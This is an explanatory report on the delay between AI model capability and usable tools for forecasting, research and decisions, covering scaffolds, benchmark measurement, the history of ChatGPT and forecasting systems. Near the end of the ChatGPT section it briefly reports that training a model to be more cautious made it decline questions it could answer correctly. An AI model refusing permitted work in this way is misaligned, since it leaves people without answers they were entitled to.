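# The lag between AI model capabilities and usable tools for forecasting, research and decisions

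## What does it mean for a tool to lag behind a model?

Application lag is the time between when an AI model could support a use and when people routinely use a tool for it. This report covers tools for forecasting events, searching and weighing research, and helping groups reach decisions. These are epistemic tools, which help people find out what is true, judge what is likely or decide well. Builders usually make them by writing software around a general-purpose model that another company has trained, so a model can be good enough for a job well before anyone has a tool that does it.

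Some researchers think this has already happened in many cases. Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, argues in *AI for AI for Epistemics* that model quality was the main constraint on epistemic tools two years before the article appeared, but that development effort has since become a bigger constraint. It also argues that a number of very useful applications could already exist if somebody had built them. These are judgements, and the article doesn't support them with measurements. Dating the shift requires separating what a model can do from what the software around it adds.

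### The model and the software around it

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text in reply to an input, called the prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's development into stages. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines the base model for use. This may involve giving it examples from a particular field, rewarding outputs that people prefer, or rewarding answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. The result is the underlying model, which is the trained model that a tool runs on, without the software around it. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available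 at a given date.

Most people use AI models through larger systems. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. Developers also offer many models through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's program send text to the model and receive the output. API access matters for dating a lag because, from the day it opens, outside builders can make a tool without waiting for the developer to launch a product.

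The software a builder adds to a model is called a scaffold, or harness. A forecasting scaffold might prompt the model for search queries, run the searches, give it the articles, request a probability five times and report the median. When a scaffold lets a model take actions, see the results and choose the next step towards a goal, the two together are called an agent. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, by the research institute Epoch AI, sorts additions to a finished model into tool use, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for further training. It measures each one's benefit as a "compute-equivalent gain", the increase in training computation that would have improved the model by the same amount.

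Further training is the hardest item on that list to classify, because it changes the model itself. The simplest convention is to treat a retrained version as a new underlying model with its own release date. Otherwise an improvement in the model could be mistaken for an improvement in the tool.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasting gives the clearest measurements of the lag because events eventually provide the ground truth, an independent answer to score an output against. Two scores appear repeatedly in this work.

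The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0. If a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens, and 30% and 60% to two events that do not, the squared differences are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. Their mean is about 0.163. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

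The forecasting site Metaculus also uses a peer score, which measures how much better a forecaster did than others on the same questions. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the calculation starts from the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The peer score is the average difference between that number and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. If two forecasters give an event probabilities of 80% and 50% and it happens, the logarithms are about −0.22 and −0.69, so their scores are +47 and −47. The peer scores on any question sum to zero.

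Both scores reward people for stating the probability they believe. But scores from different settings are hard to compare, because a Brier score depends on how hard the questions were and a peer score depends on who else took part. A system that scores +10 against casual forecasters may score 0 against experts.

### Three dates and two lags

The application lag consists of a build lag followed by an uptake lag. The build lag starts when a model first suffices, meaning that some available model could support the use if it had suitable software. It ends with the first usable tool, one that lets a member of the intended group get the result without help from the people who built it. The uptake lag runs from then until routine use, when the intended users rely on the tool in their ordinary work and not only in a trial.

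In a hypothetical example, the staff of a grant-making charity want software that checks whether the sources cited in a proposal support its claims. In March 2023 a company releases a model that could do this. In May 2024 a start-up launches a website that the staff can use unaided, and by March 2025 they use it on every proposal. The build lag, from model to website, is 14 months. The uptake lag, from website to routine use, is 10 months. The application lag is the sum of the two, 24 months.

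Now suppose that someone runs the March 2023 model inside the start-up's finished software and finds that it misses half the bad citations, and that the earliest model that does the job is from February 2024. The build lag falls to 3 months and the application lag to 13. The other 11 months were an apparent lag, because no model could yet support the tool and so more programmers would not have helped.

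The split between build lag and uptake lag matters because different work shortens each. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which argues for speeding up helpful applications, similarly separates preparing data and scaffolds from removing barriers to adoption, such as poor interfaces and weak demand. Interfaces are a borderline case. If only programmers can operate the software, the charity's staff do not yet have a usable tool, so time spent improving the interface belongs to the build lag. The build lag can be zero if builders prepare their scaffold in advance and only have to switch to the new model on the day it appears in the API.

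### Why it is hard to say when a model first sufficed

People record launch dates and usage figures, but nobody records the day a model becomes good enough for a job that no tool yet does. Benchmarks, the standard tests whose results developers publish with a new model, are only a limited guide to when that happens. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests and usefulness in practice. Some tests are outdated or cover a narrow set of tasks, and some models' training data included the test questions.

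A tester can observe a model only through a prompt and software, and the software changes the score. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. The model solved 33% when testers made little effort to draw out its ability and 62.2% when they made a lot. If a use required solving half the problems, someone who saw only the lower figure would think models became good enough for it later than they did.

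The best available test of whether a tool lagged behind a model is to run a later scaffold on the earlier model. If the earlier model performs well enough for the intended use, it could already have supported the tool, so the lag was real. If it fails and a newer model succeeds in the same scaffold, the tool needed a better model.

Figures that *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects for coding tasks show how the reading works. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% of the problems in a scaffold named SWE-agent, 49.0% in a version with added tools and 53.6% in another scaffold, PatchPilot. With the newer Claude Opus 4 in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-agent with tools rose from 49.0% to 73.2%. Imagine a product that becomes useful at 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could support it, and a builder who had only the basic SWE-agent needed better software. If the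 product becomes useful only at 70%, no scaffold in the survey's range lifts the older model that far, and the builder needed Opus 4. (Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, so part of the spread between scaffolds may belong to the model.)

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, has come closest to running this test across several years of models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent has an even chance of success. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) retested a number of older models in January, when it moved to new tasks and new testing software. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.6 minutes, and GPT-5, from August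 2025, had one of 214 minutes, about sixty times as long. METR did not search for the scaffold that would suit GPT-4 best, so a different one might have raised its figure. Still, the gap is far larger than any that a change of scaffold has produced in these comparisons. This suggests that people who wanted an agent for hour-long programming tasks in 2023 lacked a capable enough model, whatever software they wrote.

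### What can go wrong with the test

An older model can perform worse in a newer scaffold. METR compared its old and new testing software on the same tasks and found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in the old one. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes in the old software and 6.0 minutes in the new. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could not have run without substantial changes to the way the scaffold calls tools. Testers therefore need to adapt a newer scaffold to an older model, since a failure without that adaptation is only weak evidence of what the model can't do.

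A faulty connection between a scaffold and a test can lower scores even more. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) describes a benchmark study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the test and 73.4% with the full one. It also notes that many comparisons rest on single runs. Without repeated runs of the same model in the same scaffold, nobody can tell whether a difference comes from the software or from chance.

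The opposite error is to credit the model with work that the scaffold does. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, without retraining it. The tasks were questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. Each strong model was given 5% of the questions with their answers and refined its scaffold over several rounds before submitting it for a test on thousands of other questions. The best scaffold raised the weaker model's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91. Most of the improvement came from moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary code, sorting questions by type and enforcing the answer format. On one of the four question sets, the scaffolds in effect turned the problem into a list of rules.

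Such a result shows that a tool was possible earlier if people at the time could have written the same rules, but not if the scaffold relies on knowledge from a stronger model that did not yet exist. A fair test uses only methods and components that were available on the earlier date. Forecasting raises a related problem, because a new scaffold that searches today's web will find the answers to old questions. Forethought suggests training models with strict historical cut-offs, so that researchers can test methods on past questions whose outcomes are not in the training data.

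Developers also withdraw old models. This is partly why METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and it had to test one early GPT-4 version on the old software before OpenAI retired the model. For some tools, the decisive experiment is no longer possible, so the date when models became good enough will remain an estimate.

How much a scaffold can add seems to depend on the model's generation, at least in programming. In the survey, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores vary by 20 percentage points across scaffolds, while those of Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 stay between 73.2% and 77.6%. METR (2026) reported in February that two commercial coding products, Claude Code and Codex, gave no significant advantage over its own general-purpose scaffolds, which were not tuned to any family of models. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of resampled comparisons for Opus 4.5, which is about chance,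 and Codex came out ahead in 14.5% for GPT-5. For even newer models, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 0.3% of the variance in success to the scaffold, 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task. Two of its three models scored almost the same in every scaffold, but the third scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one of them.

The scaffold did change the cost. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and developers charge by the token. A model is therefore not yet sufficient for a tool if it can support the tool only at a cost no user would pay.

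These studies cover programming, where developers have trained models intensively and a computer can check most answers. Their finding that scaffolds add little may not hold for forecasts or public consultations.

### Good enough for whom?

Any date for when a model became good enough for a task assumes a tolerable error rate. METR publishes time horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%, and the 80% horizon is shorter because agents are more reliable on shorter tasks. It does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

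The choice of reliability threshold can shift the start of the lag by many months. METR estimates that since 2023 the length of task the best models can complete with 50% reliability has doubled about every 131 days, and it finds very similar trends at 80%. Suppose that at the reliability a user requires, a model can handle tasks only a quarter as long as at 50%. Models then reach any given task length two doublings later, which is 262 days, or nearly nine months. Someone who dates the lag from the 50% threshold would wrongly blame tool builders for those nine months, when no model was yet reliable enough for the user's needs.

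An average success rate also doesn't show which tasks a model can do reliably. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. Users who know which tasks fall into which group can rely on the model for some of them immediately, but other users must check every output, which may take more time and money than the model saves. A journalist looking for leads can discard nine bad suggestions out of ten, but a doctor who wants a summary of the evidence on a drug can't accept that error rate. The application lag may therefore have begun years earlier for the journalist than for the doctor, even with the same tool and model.

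### Overhang, hidden ability and ordinary spread

People often discuss this subject as capability overhang, which OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. An overhang is the size of a gap at one moment and a lag is a length of time, so one can grow while the other shrinks. If some measure of ability doubles every six months and tools run a year behind models, the tools deliver a quarter of what the newest model could. If progress then speeds up to a doubling every three months and the lag shrinks to nine months, the tools deliver an eighth, so the overhang has grown even though builders and users have become faster.

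Hidden ability, meaning what a model can do but testers have not managed to draw out, is different from an application lag. Safety researchers worry about it because a dangerous skill might go unnoticed. METR's example protocol for evaluations, for instance, suggests a safety margin for abilities that later improvements could unlock, and METR (2024) used agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to estimate how large such gains might be. Hidden ability makes the start of an application lag harder to date, but a lag can also exist when the ability is well known. For example, everyone may know that a model can summarise a thousand public comments while no town hall has software that does so.

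People disagree about how much hidden ability remains in models. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies move on to the next model before they have properly explored the present one, as happened with GPT-3, most of whose now-familiar abilities were unknown at its release. One commenter replied that the amount of hidden ability had probably shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because newer training methods bring out much of what is easy to reach. The commenter guessed that very heavy spending on computation when a model runs might give it the abilities expected of models 6 to 12 months later, but would be impractically expensive. Another commenter posed the scaffold test as a challenge, asking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones with maximum effort. Nobody in the discussion gave an example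 of a task on which an older model had done so.

Finally, the ordinary spread of a finished product begins only once the product exists, so it excludes the build lag. It overlaps with the uptake lag but can continue for decades after the intended users have come to rely on the tool, as other trades and countries adopt it. The time from a product's launch to its millionth user measures spread, and it can be very short even if the model had been ready for years before the launch.

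## Did ChatGPT reveal abilities that were already there?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a million people had used it within five days. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from May 2020, took up to two years to reach a million users, according to *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (Thompson, 2022). Yet several of ChatGPT's makers have said that its underlying model was barely more capable than models outside developers had been able to use for most of 2022. If they are right, the public was responding to something other than a jump in ability, and someone could have built the product earlier.

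### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI opened its API in 2020 as a private beta, with models from the GPT-3 family. These models continued whatever text a developer sent, so they might respond to a question with more questions. John Schulman, the OpenAI cofounder who led the work on ChatGPT, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that developers had to write an elaborate prompt with examples in it to get an answer. In November 2021, OpenAI removed the waiting list, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start immediately (OpenAI, 2021).

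InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with extra training to follow instructions, followed in January 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that OpenAI was making it the default for all its customers. A new base model, GPT-3.5, finished training early that year, according to the post that introduced ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI released the first instruction-following version of GPT-3.5 in its API as text-davinci-002, which the model directory FindAIList dates to March 2022. ChatGPT is a version of GPT-3.5 with further training on dialogue.

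Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has estimated that the model for ChatGPT was in the API for about ten months before the company made the chatbot. Jan Leike, who led the team working on getting models to do what users want, similarly told MIT Technology Review that the same basic models had been available for "almost a year" (Heaven, 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*). Schulman said in the same interview that ChatGPT did not differ substantially from the earlier models on standard benchmarks.

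InstructGPT, which was still a version of GPT-3, came out ten months before ChatGPT launched. The first GPT-3.5 model came to the API about two months after InstructGPT. Altman and Leike were speaking loosely, but the difference matters when measuring the lag, because each possible starting date reflects a different assumption about what ChatGPT needed.

| Possible start of the build lag | Date | Time to launch | Correct if |
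|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 30 months | GPT-3 was good enough with the right software |
| InstructGPT | January 2022 | 10 months | Training to follow instructions was enough |
| First GPT-3.5 model in the API | March 2022 | 8 to 9 months | The chatbot needed the newer base model, but no training on dialogue |
| ChatGPT's own model | 30 November 2022 | None | The chatbot needed training on dialogue |

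The last row follows from the convention that a retrained model counts as a new one. If that convention is applied strictly, ChatGPT, the best-known example of a tool that lagged behind its model, may have had no build lag.

The first row is the least likely. In 2020 Jason Rohrer, an independent game developer, put a chatbot that ran on GPT-3 on a public website called Project December. The chatbot could hold a conversation in character, so some kind of chatbot was possible two years before ChatGPT. But playing a character is much less demanding than answering questions and helping with code, which people later used ChatGPT for.

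### Was it the interface?

A chat window lets people make a poor request, see the result and correct it. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable than its predecessors, and that going back and forth helped users get what they wanted. OpenAI's Playground already let developers type prompts and read the results on a web page, so a web page alone was not enough. But the Playground was meant for trying out prototypes, and few people outside software had a reason to visit it.

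Patel asked Schulman whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public tools. Part of Schulman's answer comes close to the test of running an older model in newer software. OpenAI had released another instruction-following model shortly before ChatGPT, and Schulman thought that putting a "chat wrapper" on it would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT. That model wrote well, including poetry, but was worse at getting facts right and recognising its own limits. This is the best evidence that the interface mattered, but it is one person's recollection, without measurements. The model was also only slightly older than ChatGPT, so its quality does not show that the models of January or March would have been good enough.

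The main rival explanation is that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on dialogue. OpenAI had people write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue. Trainers then ranked alternative replies. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to score replies, then adjusted the chatbot to produce replies that scored highly. Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that the conversational data had a "big positive impact".

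Schulman told Patel that the chat format may have helped because it gave the people who wrote and ranked training examples a clearer task. For earlier models, they had to judge whether one piece of text was a helpful continuation of another, which is vague. Most people already have an idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so with chat their examples and judgements became more consistent, and so did the model's behaviour. Small amounts of data could also have a large effect. Early versions claimed to have sent emails or called a taxi, and Schulman recalled that about 30 examples were enough to teach the model that it could not do such things.

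A related explanation is that ChatGPT was better at working out what people meant. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports a controlled comparison, although it tested the earlier InstructGPT rather than ChatGPT. People preferred outputs from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to outputs from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They were comparing pieces of text, so neither a chat window nor a lower price can explain the preference.

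The result also weakens Schulman's point about benchmarks. Users much preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 even though it did slightly worse on some academic tests, so a model can become far more useful without scoring higher on benchmarks. Similar scores for ChatGPT and its predecessors are poor evidence that the predecessors would have served the public equally well. But InstructGPT became the default in the API in January 2022, and no rush of users followed. Better understanding of instructions was not enough to cause one, at least while only developers came across the model.

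ChatGPT was also free during what OpenAI called a research preview, whereas FindAIList lists text-davinci-002 at $0.02 per 1,000 tokens. At that rate, a conversation that uses 3,000 tokens costs 6 cents, and a start-up with a million users who each had one such conversation a day would owe OpenAI $60,000 a day. OpenAI could choose to cover the cost of running its own model. Because ChatGPT was free, we don't know how many people would have paid a few cents or a few dollars to try it in its first week.

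All of these changes reached the public on 30 November, when OpenAI released its first free chat window for people outside the industry, with a newly trained model behind it. To measure each change's effect, someone would have had to give similar groups of people the March model and the November model in the same window, and charge some of them. Without that comparison, the number of users only measures the changes' combined effect. Leike told Heaven that the team did not understand what was driving ChatGPT's popularity.

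### Why outside developers did not build it

Altman has said he expected somebody else to build a chatbot on the API. He believed people wanted to talk to these models, and recalled that OpenAI kept telling developers so, but they "wouldn't quite do it".

OpenAI's rules gave developers a good reason not to build a general-purpose chatbot. From the start, the company reviewed every application before it could go live. In its 2020 announcement of the API, OpenAI wrote that open-ended applications were "especially susceptible to misuse", and it recommended limits on topics, on the length of inputs and outputs, and on who could use the product. A general-purpose chatbot lacks most of those limits.

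Threads on OpenAI's developer forum show how the company applied the policy. In *Safety guidance*, a developer planning a chatbot that could discuss anything was told that open-ended chatbots were "a disallowed use case". The developer then quoted the written guidelines, under which OpenAI occasionally approved social chatbots if their makers could keep them to a short list of topics. In *Is it allowed if I use the API*, the answer was no, because people might become attached to the chatbot, misuse it or ask it for medical or legal advice. OpenAI was more receptive to narrow products. In *Are we allowed to create public-facing (custom trained) support chat bots*, a developer who wanted to make a technical support bot for one company was told that this was a good use, subject to review.

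According to the old request form, OpenAI typically responded within two business days, so the obstacle for a general chatbot was the likely refusal rather than the wait. Developers also faced changes in the rules. One complained in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* that a change had ruled out an application halfway through its development. Futurism reported that OpenAI, applying the policy in 2021, told Rohrer to restrict his chatbot, Project December, or shut it down.

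From 25 October 2022, developers no longer had to wait for OpenAI's approval, and from 9 November they no longer had to register their applications, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). Neither entry mentions open-ended chatbots. Even if the October change did permit them, outside developers had only five weeks to build and launch one before ChatGPT appeared. The build lag for outside developers should therefore be measured from the start of API access only if the terms of that access allow the product.

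The rules cannot be the whole explanation, because they applied only to OpenAI's customers. Google had described two chatbots of its own, Meena and LaMDA, in research papers. Schulman told Patel these seemed to be mostly for entertainment, with the model taking on a persona, and were less suited to practical work such as improving a user's code. Earlier failures may also have discouraged people. Fedus said there had been so many attempts at a general-purpose chatbot that he thought this one would probably fail too.

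Developers who did want to build something like ChatGPT also lacked information and perhaps some of the means. OpenAI had not announced GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT came out (AIwire, 2022), so customers using text-davinci-002 did not know that it belonged to a new generation. Schulman could not remember whether outsiders could fine-tune GPT-3.5. If they could, he thought, they could have come fairly close to ChatGPT, but only after several rounds of having people edit the model's replies and training it on the results.

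### Why OpenAI took most of a year

OpenAI faced none of these restrictions, but it still launched ChatGPT at least eight months after its first GPT-3.5 model entered the API. It used some of that time to build the product. Schulman's team had earlier made WebGPT, which answered questions using a web browser, and concluded that the next version should be conversational because people always want to ask follow-up questions. They worked on the chat assistant for most of 2022 and gave it to friends and family to try.

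The project then nearly fell by the wayside. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI's main effort in this kind of training was on models that follow instructions, because those were the ones it sold. The first versions of GPT-4 trained in that way were sometimes amazing and sometimes unhinged, in Schulman's account, and everyone became excited about them. He recalled that people "forgot about chat for a little while". A better model had drawn attention away from a product that the existing model could already support. (Anthropic's Claude Code is a later case of a product built on ability that had gone unused.)

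The company did not expect much from the release either. According to a report quoted by Willison (2023), employees bet on how many users ChatGPT would have in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had at least one million. These employees had better access to the model than anyone, so knowing what a model can do is evidently not enough to predict whether people will want a product made from it.

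### How long was the lag, and does it generalise?

The best estimate of ChatGPT's build lag is between zero and about ten months. It was about ten months if InstructGPT would have been good enough in a chat window, and zero if the training on dialogue was indispensable. Schulman's remark about the chat wrapper suggests that the lag was between these two figures, with a somewhat worse chatbot possible some months earlier. Part of the delay was ordinary development work, including collecting conversations, and part came from OpenAI's restrictions and its distraction by GPT-4. More outside programmers would have shortened the delay only if OpenAI had let them release what they made.

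ChatGPT alone is not enough evidence to assume a similar lag for tools that forecast events or weigh medical evidence. It is a single case, and it is famous because it succeeded. Including the earlier chatbots that Fedus had in mind would change the estimate of how often a model is ready and only the product is missing.

ChatGPT could also succeed while making many mistakes. OpenAI warned at the launch that it sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, and that rewording a question could change whether it answered at all. Schulman told Heaven that factual errors were the team's biggest concern before the release, but they went ahead because ChatGPT seemed a bit more factual than the models already available. That is a reasonable standard for a free preview whose users can dismiss a bad answer and try again. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said in the same interview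 that a search tool has to behave very differently from a playful chatbot, and that even one false statement had become a big issue for Google and Microsoft.

The method that improved ChatGPT may also work less well for tools that forecast events or weigh evidence. It relied on people who could read two replies and tell which was more helpful. They can do this for a letter or a recipe, but someone who reads two forecasts of next year's inflation can't tell which is more accurate, and may prefer the one that sounds more confident. OpenAI acknowledged a version of this problem in its launch post. It wrote that this stage of training had no source of truth, and that training the model to be more cautious led it to decline questions it could answer correctly.

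## What had to be added to models before they forecast well?

Researchers can measure how much each part of a forecasting scaffold contributes once the outcomes are known. The earliest tests used almost no scaffold. In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered GPT-4 in a tournament that Metaculus ran from July to October 2023. Their prompt told the model to act as a superforecaster, someone with a proven record as one of the most accurate forecasters, and to give arguments on both sides and base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past. They then added each question and its background text from Metaculus.

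On the 23 yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 had a Brier score of 0.20, against 0.07 for the median forecast of the human crowd. With so few questions, its score was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.25 that anyone gets by always answering 50%. GPT-4 had no access to current news. For example, it had only the background text when asked whether American car workers would strike before 19 September. The test therefore couldn't show whether the model reasoned badly about the future or just lacked information.

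### The first full scaffold

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, separated the two. They first tested 14 models without news on 914 questions from five forecasting sites. Most did about as badly as a constant 50%. The best, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, scored 0.208, and the human crowd scored 0.149. They then built a scaffold that works as follows:

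1. The model writes search queries. One prompt asks for queries about the question itself, and another first splits it into sub-questions. For an election, the sub-questions might lead to articles on campaign finances and the economy as well as polls.
2. The scaffold sends the queries to two news services and collects articles from before the date of the simulated forecast.
3. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a cheaper model, rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, and the scaffold drops the low-rated ones. Using only the openings saves 70% of the cost of this step.
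4. GPT-3.5-Turbo summarises the remaining articles, and the forecasting model receives the 15 most relevant summaries.
5. The forecasting model follows written instructions. It rephrases the question, argues for each outcome, weighs the arguments and gives a first probability, then checks this for overconfidence and against base rates.
6. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4, meaning one that the team had trained further, forecasts from the same summaries without the instructions.
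7. The scaffold takes three forecasts from each version and combines the six in a trimmed mean, an average that discounts extreme values.

To make the training examples for step 6, the team had GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 produce 73,632 forecasts with written reasoning on older questions. They kept the 13,253 that were more accurate than the crowd's forecast and within 15 percentage points of it, since accurate forecasts further from the crowd's might have taught the model to be overconfident. The team then trained GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent.

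The complete system scored 0.179, about halfway between the best bare model's score and the crowd's. Halawi and colleagues then ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see how much worse it got. The score was 0.186 without fine-tuning and 0.206 without fine-tuning or news retrieval. News retrieval therefore accounts for 0.020 of the improvement and fine-tuning for 0.007, so GPT-4 had mainly lacked information. The instructions in step 5, which the team had picked from 15 candidates, improved on the bare model by only 0.002, which is within the margin of error.

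A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in the same scaffold scored 0.183, so an even older model could nearly match the full system. But its training examples came from GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, so nobody could have produced them when GPT-3.5 was new.

The system still lost to the crowd overall, partly because it rarely gave very low probabilities, even when an event had become very unlikely. It beat the crowd slightly, scoring 0.240 against 0.247, on forecasts for which the crowd was unsure, the question was still fairly new and the search had found at least five relevant articles. These made up only 22% of all forecasts.

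### Letting the model direct the search

Halawi's scaffold writes all its search queries before the model reads anything. In agentic search, the model reads the first results and then decides what to look for next. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) at the investment firm Bridgewater compared the two approaches in *AIA Forecaster*. They used ForecastBench, a benchmark with questions from forecasting sites, prediction markets (where people bet on events) and data series such as share prices.

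Alur and colleagues' forecaster scored 0.1230 without search, 0.1174 with three queries fixed in advance, and 0.1140 with agentic search using the same search provider (lower is better). With a weaker provider, fixed queries scored 0.1217, hardly better than no search. This helps explain why some earlier studies found search useless. Another reason is that those studies often put the current market price in the prompt, and that price already reflects most of the news. Alur and colleagues point out that one earlier system would have forecast better by repeating the price it was given.

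The gain from search was far larger in a live test in August 2025. On 64 market questions that closed within days, the forecaster scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. The score without search was worse than it would have got by always answering 50%. The value of search varies a great deal with the questions, and these depended on very recent events.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) gives an example of what agentic search involves. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the model's forecast started at 50% and fell to 5% after a search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail. The forecast rose to 65% when the model found the presidential order and learned that Google Maps had changed its label. Several more searches did not settle the question. At the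 last step, the model finally took into account that WorldAtlas used fixed map images, which someone would have to redraw, and it submitted 28%. The site did not change the name in time. Four other runs of the same model did not consider that the images would have to be redrawn, and the average forecast of all five runs was 57%.

### Combining forecasts

Averaging made that forecast worse than the best run, but nobody knows in advance which run will be best. Averaging helps over many questions because of an identity that holds for squared errors:

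error of the average forecast = average error of the forecasts − their average squared distance from the mean

Suppose two runs of a model give 60% and 80% to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Averaging the two forecasts gives 70%, which has a squared error of 0.09. The improvement of 0.01 is the squared distance of each run from that average, so averaging would have gained nothing if both runs had given 70%. In Alur and colleagues' tests, the average of ten runs scored 0.1140 and a single run scored 0.1182. On a larger set of questions, most of the benefit came from the first five runs.

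Since the gain depends on disagreement, runs of different models should help more than repeated runs of one. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested this on 113 Metaculus questions. They tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one. The best combination had two forecasts from a fine-tuned open model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only third best alone, but leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where constant 50% forecasts earn 0 and perfect ones 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because those two made such similar forecasts that either could replace the other. The differences are small for 113 questions, and the researchers calculated no confidence intervals.

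Adding more models, or more varied ones, does not always improve a combined forecast. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) reports that choosing the most dissimilar models did not reliably improve predictions, although a well-chosen group could beat a larger one. When Metaculus combined the bots in its spring 2026 tournament, starting with the strongest, the results got worse beyond about ten bots. Variety does seem to matter when models discuss their forecasts. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model.

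A builder can also have another model read all the forecasts and produce a final one. The simplest version that Alur and colleagues tried scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They then had the supervising model look for disagreements among the ten runs, such as two different base rates, and search for evidence to resolve them. Its new forecast replaced the average only if it reported high confidence. This version scored 0.1125.

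That is an improvement of 0.0015 over the average, and it may be noise. Alur and colleagues measured the score of a single run in two experiments and got 0.1182 and 0.1199, a larger difference of 0.0017. Murphy tried a similar method on other ForecastBench questions and found it worse than a simple mean.

Even so, a leading commercial system uses a model in this role. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes Cassi's system, which led the benchmark in July 2026. The system generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current information and filters it for relevance and recency. Several models then forecast, and another analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability. Apart from that last model, the outline is similar to Halawi's from more than two years earlier. Cassi's rank doesn't show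 which stage was responsible for the system's performance.

### Correcting the final probability

Language models often hedge, giving 60% where the evidence supports 85%. Builders can correct for this with Platt scaling, which moves every forecast away from 50% by a fixed rule. In the form that Alur and colleagues use, a forecast p becomes

p′ = p^α / (p^α + (1 − p)^α)

with α = √3, or about 1.73. A forecast of 70% becomes 81%, one of 30% becomes 19%, and 50% stays where it is. If the event happens, the change from 70% to 81% improves the squared error from 0.09 to 0.035. If it doesn't, the error rises from 0.49 to 0.66. The correction therefore pays only if events that the model puts at 70% actually happen more than about 76% of the time.

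For Alur and colleagues, scaling improved the average forecast's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than agentic search had given over fixed queries. Their complete system also scored 0.1076, so it is unclear whether the supervising model still contributed anything after scaling. Metaculus (2026) rescaled the forecasts of bots from early 2025 and found a gain of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

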